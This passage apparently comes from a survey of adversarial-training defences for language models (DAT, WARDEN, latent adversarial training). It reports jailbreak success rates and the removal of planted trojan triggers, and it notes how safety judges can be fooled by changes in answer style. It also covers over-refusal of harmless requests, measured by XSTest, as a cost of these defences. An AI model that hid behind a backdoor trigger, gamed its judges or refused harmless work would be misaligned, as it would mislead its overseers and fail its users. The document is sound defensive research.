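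The harmful requests used for training came from the benchmark HarmBench, and the 100 used for testing came from another, JailbreakBench. The table gives the share of test requests on which each attack succeeded against Meta's Llama 3 8B. "Diffusion requests" are prompts written by a diffusion model, and "any attack" counts a request if any of five methods succeeded on it. The last column is the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

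| Training | Optimised suffix | Scrambled text | Diffusion requests | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT (token and embedding attacks) | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion requests, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The row without perturbations shows most clearly that the two parts of DAT protect against different attacks. Training on new requests alone protected the model against similar requests but left it vulnerable to scrambled text, while CAT did the opposite. On Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from Alibaba, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests after CAT, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT.

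However, most of DAT's advantage comes from one column, where the test requests come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training requests. Against the other attacks on Llama 3, DAT and CAT do about equally well. Hu and colleagues showed that requests from this kind of generator transfer well between models, which makes them a real threat. But the paper reports no results for past-tense or translated requests, the failures that motivated the work. The experiment is strong evidence that training on a missing kind of request helps with that kind, but weaker evidence that such training closes the gap for natural language in general.

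Two further experiments varied the number and effectiveness of the sampled requests used in training. As the number kept for each harmful answer rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion requests fell from 54% to 22%. (The models in this test scored about 40% on XSTest, which may explain why 22% is lower than the table's figure.) When the model was trained on the 16 least effective requests out of 1,000, attacks succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 22% for the 16 most effective and 54% for a single highly effective request per answer. The quality of the new text mattered more than the amount, but Hu and colleagues defined quality by success against the model. The comparison therefore supports searching for hard examples at least as much as it supports imitating the natural distribution.

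Llama 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 64%, but both CAT and DAT lowered its XSTest score by 19.6 points. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. If all harmless requests were like these, then by the break-even formula from the stop-sign discussion, CAT would be worthwhile only if attackers sent more than 62% of requests, and DAT only if they sent more than 23%. Most users' requests sound less dangerous, so the true thresholds are probably much lower.

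DAT also needs a starting list of harmful answers. It can find new ways of asking for something on the list, but it has no systematic way to find harms that its designers left out.

### Reweighting the requests already in the data

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps CAT's training requests but changes how much each one counts. Its method, WARDEN, weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ) and adjusts τ during training. With τ = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get 12% and 88% of the weight. With τ = 10, they get 45% and 55%, close to the equal weights of an ordinary average.

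This is distributionally robust optimisation with a limit on Kullback-Leibler divergence, applied to losses that are already worst-case. On Mistral 7B, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for one variant of CAT and from 10.0% to 5.6% for another. On Llama 3, one version stopped every attack but answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless queries.

WARDEN can emphasise a rare past-tense request only if the data already contain one. Group DRO had the same limitation on Waterbirds when the minority groups were missing. DAT and WARDEN could be combined, with DAT supplying new requests and WARDEN concentrating on the hardest.

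### Perturbing internal activations

For failures that designers cannot describe as inputs, latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Let f be the early layers, which turn an input into internal activations, and g the later layers, which turn the activations into an output. The two objectives are:

ordinary adversarial training: average of max L(g(f(x + δ)), y)

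latent adversarial training: average of max L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Redwood gives the example of a model that behaves badly only when it sees a blockchain from 2030. A perturbation might directly set the activations that the blockchain would cause, and training could then remove the bad behaviour without anyone finding the trigger.

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) used the name "latent adversarial training" for a defence of image classifiers against small pixel changes. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aimed more broadly for robustness to shifts between development and use that nobody can specify in advance, including new attacks and rare accidents. They state that they are not defending against someone who can alter a model's activations.

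In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper compares this to designing a building to carry five times its expected load. The analogy is only partly convincing. A floor that holds five tonnes will hold one because all loads push downwards, but a model that withstands large perturbations in one layer may still fail under a smaller change of another kind. Many activation patterns also correspond to no possible input, so some of the training may prepare the model for situations that can never arise.

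Casper and colleagues tested LAT on three tasks. They planted trojans, which are hidden responses to particular triggers, and then trained the models on clean data. On ImageNet, LAT improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training often made the network more vulnerable to those attacks. On Redwood's injury data, including the contractors' handwritten attacks, LAT's advantage was only about 1%. With Llama 2, LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbations did on one data set and worse on another. Some settings of every method entrenched the trojans further.

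The researchers chose which layer to perturb partly by its robust performance, so the results are somewhat optimistic for truly unforeseen failures, much like those of a domain generalisation method tuned on the test domain. They also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and had no principled way to choose ε.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the search at a particular bad behaviour. They worked with five models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. Ordinary preference training on harmless answers did little to remove this behaviour. On one model, it raised the average harmlessness score with the keyword present from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7.

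The LAT researchers suggest that their method is a solution for the kind of hidden behaviour that survived adversarial training in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments. The result is encouraging, but the LAT researchers knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and trained on examples of harmful text, so only the trigger was unknown. All their models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

They also combined LAT with embedding perturbations to protect Llama 3 8B. Six kinds of attack succeeded on average 19.6% of the time against the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training and 1.8% after the combined method. The protected model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests in their own test.

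Hu and colleagues later tested the released version of this model. Diffusion requests succeeded 94% of the time, and the model scored 44.4% on XSTest, compared with 66.0% for the original. So in this case, perturbing activations did not make up for the kinds of request missing from training, and the loss of helpfulness was much larger than it had appeared in the first test.

Researchers have since applied LAT to other problems. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to stop models leaking private data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) goes further towards generalisation by training on 66 statements about personality traits, with no mention of harmful requests. Harms therefore appear only in testing, which makes this a cleaner test of generalisation than training on one list of harms and testing on another.

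### How reliable the measurements are

Several researchers who developed these methods, including Schwinn, Casper and Xhonneux, have criticised how the field measures progress. They argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that the checks which exposed weak image defences may not work as well for language models. Independent researchers broke more than 50 published image defences by designing attacks for each one. Attacks on language models cost much more to run, so fewer people will have the means or incentive to repeat that work.

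An image classifier's answer is plainly right or wrong, but deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose attacks succeed half the time and the judge misses 10% of the successes, so the measured success rate is 45%. If a defence changes only the model's style and the judge now misses 34%, the measured rate falls to 33%, although the model is no safer.

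Judges can also count failed attacks as successful. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases this was true of most of the successes their judge recorded. DAT used one judge, StrongREJECT, to select its training requests and to score the final models, so errors in that judge could affect both.

Small test sets add noise, one of the problems that *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) traces through the whole evaluation process. With 100 requests, the difference between 4% and 8% for optimised suffixes could easily be chance, but the difference between 77% and 36% for any attack could not. Zhang and colleagues used only 40 requests, so one more success raises an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

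Measuring coverage is especially difficult because it means comparing answers in different wordings and languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LLM judges often change their verdict when an answer is paraphrased or translated. If a model seems safer in English than in another language, the judge may therefore be causing part of the difference.
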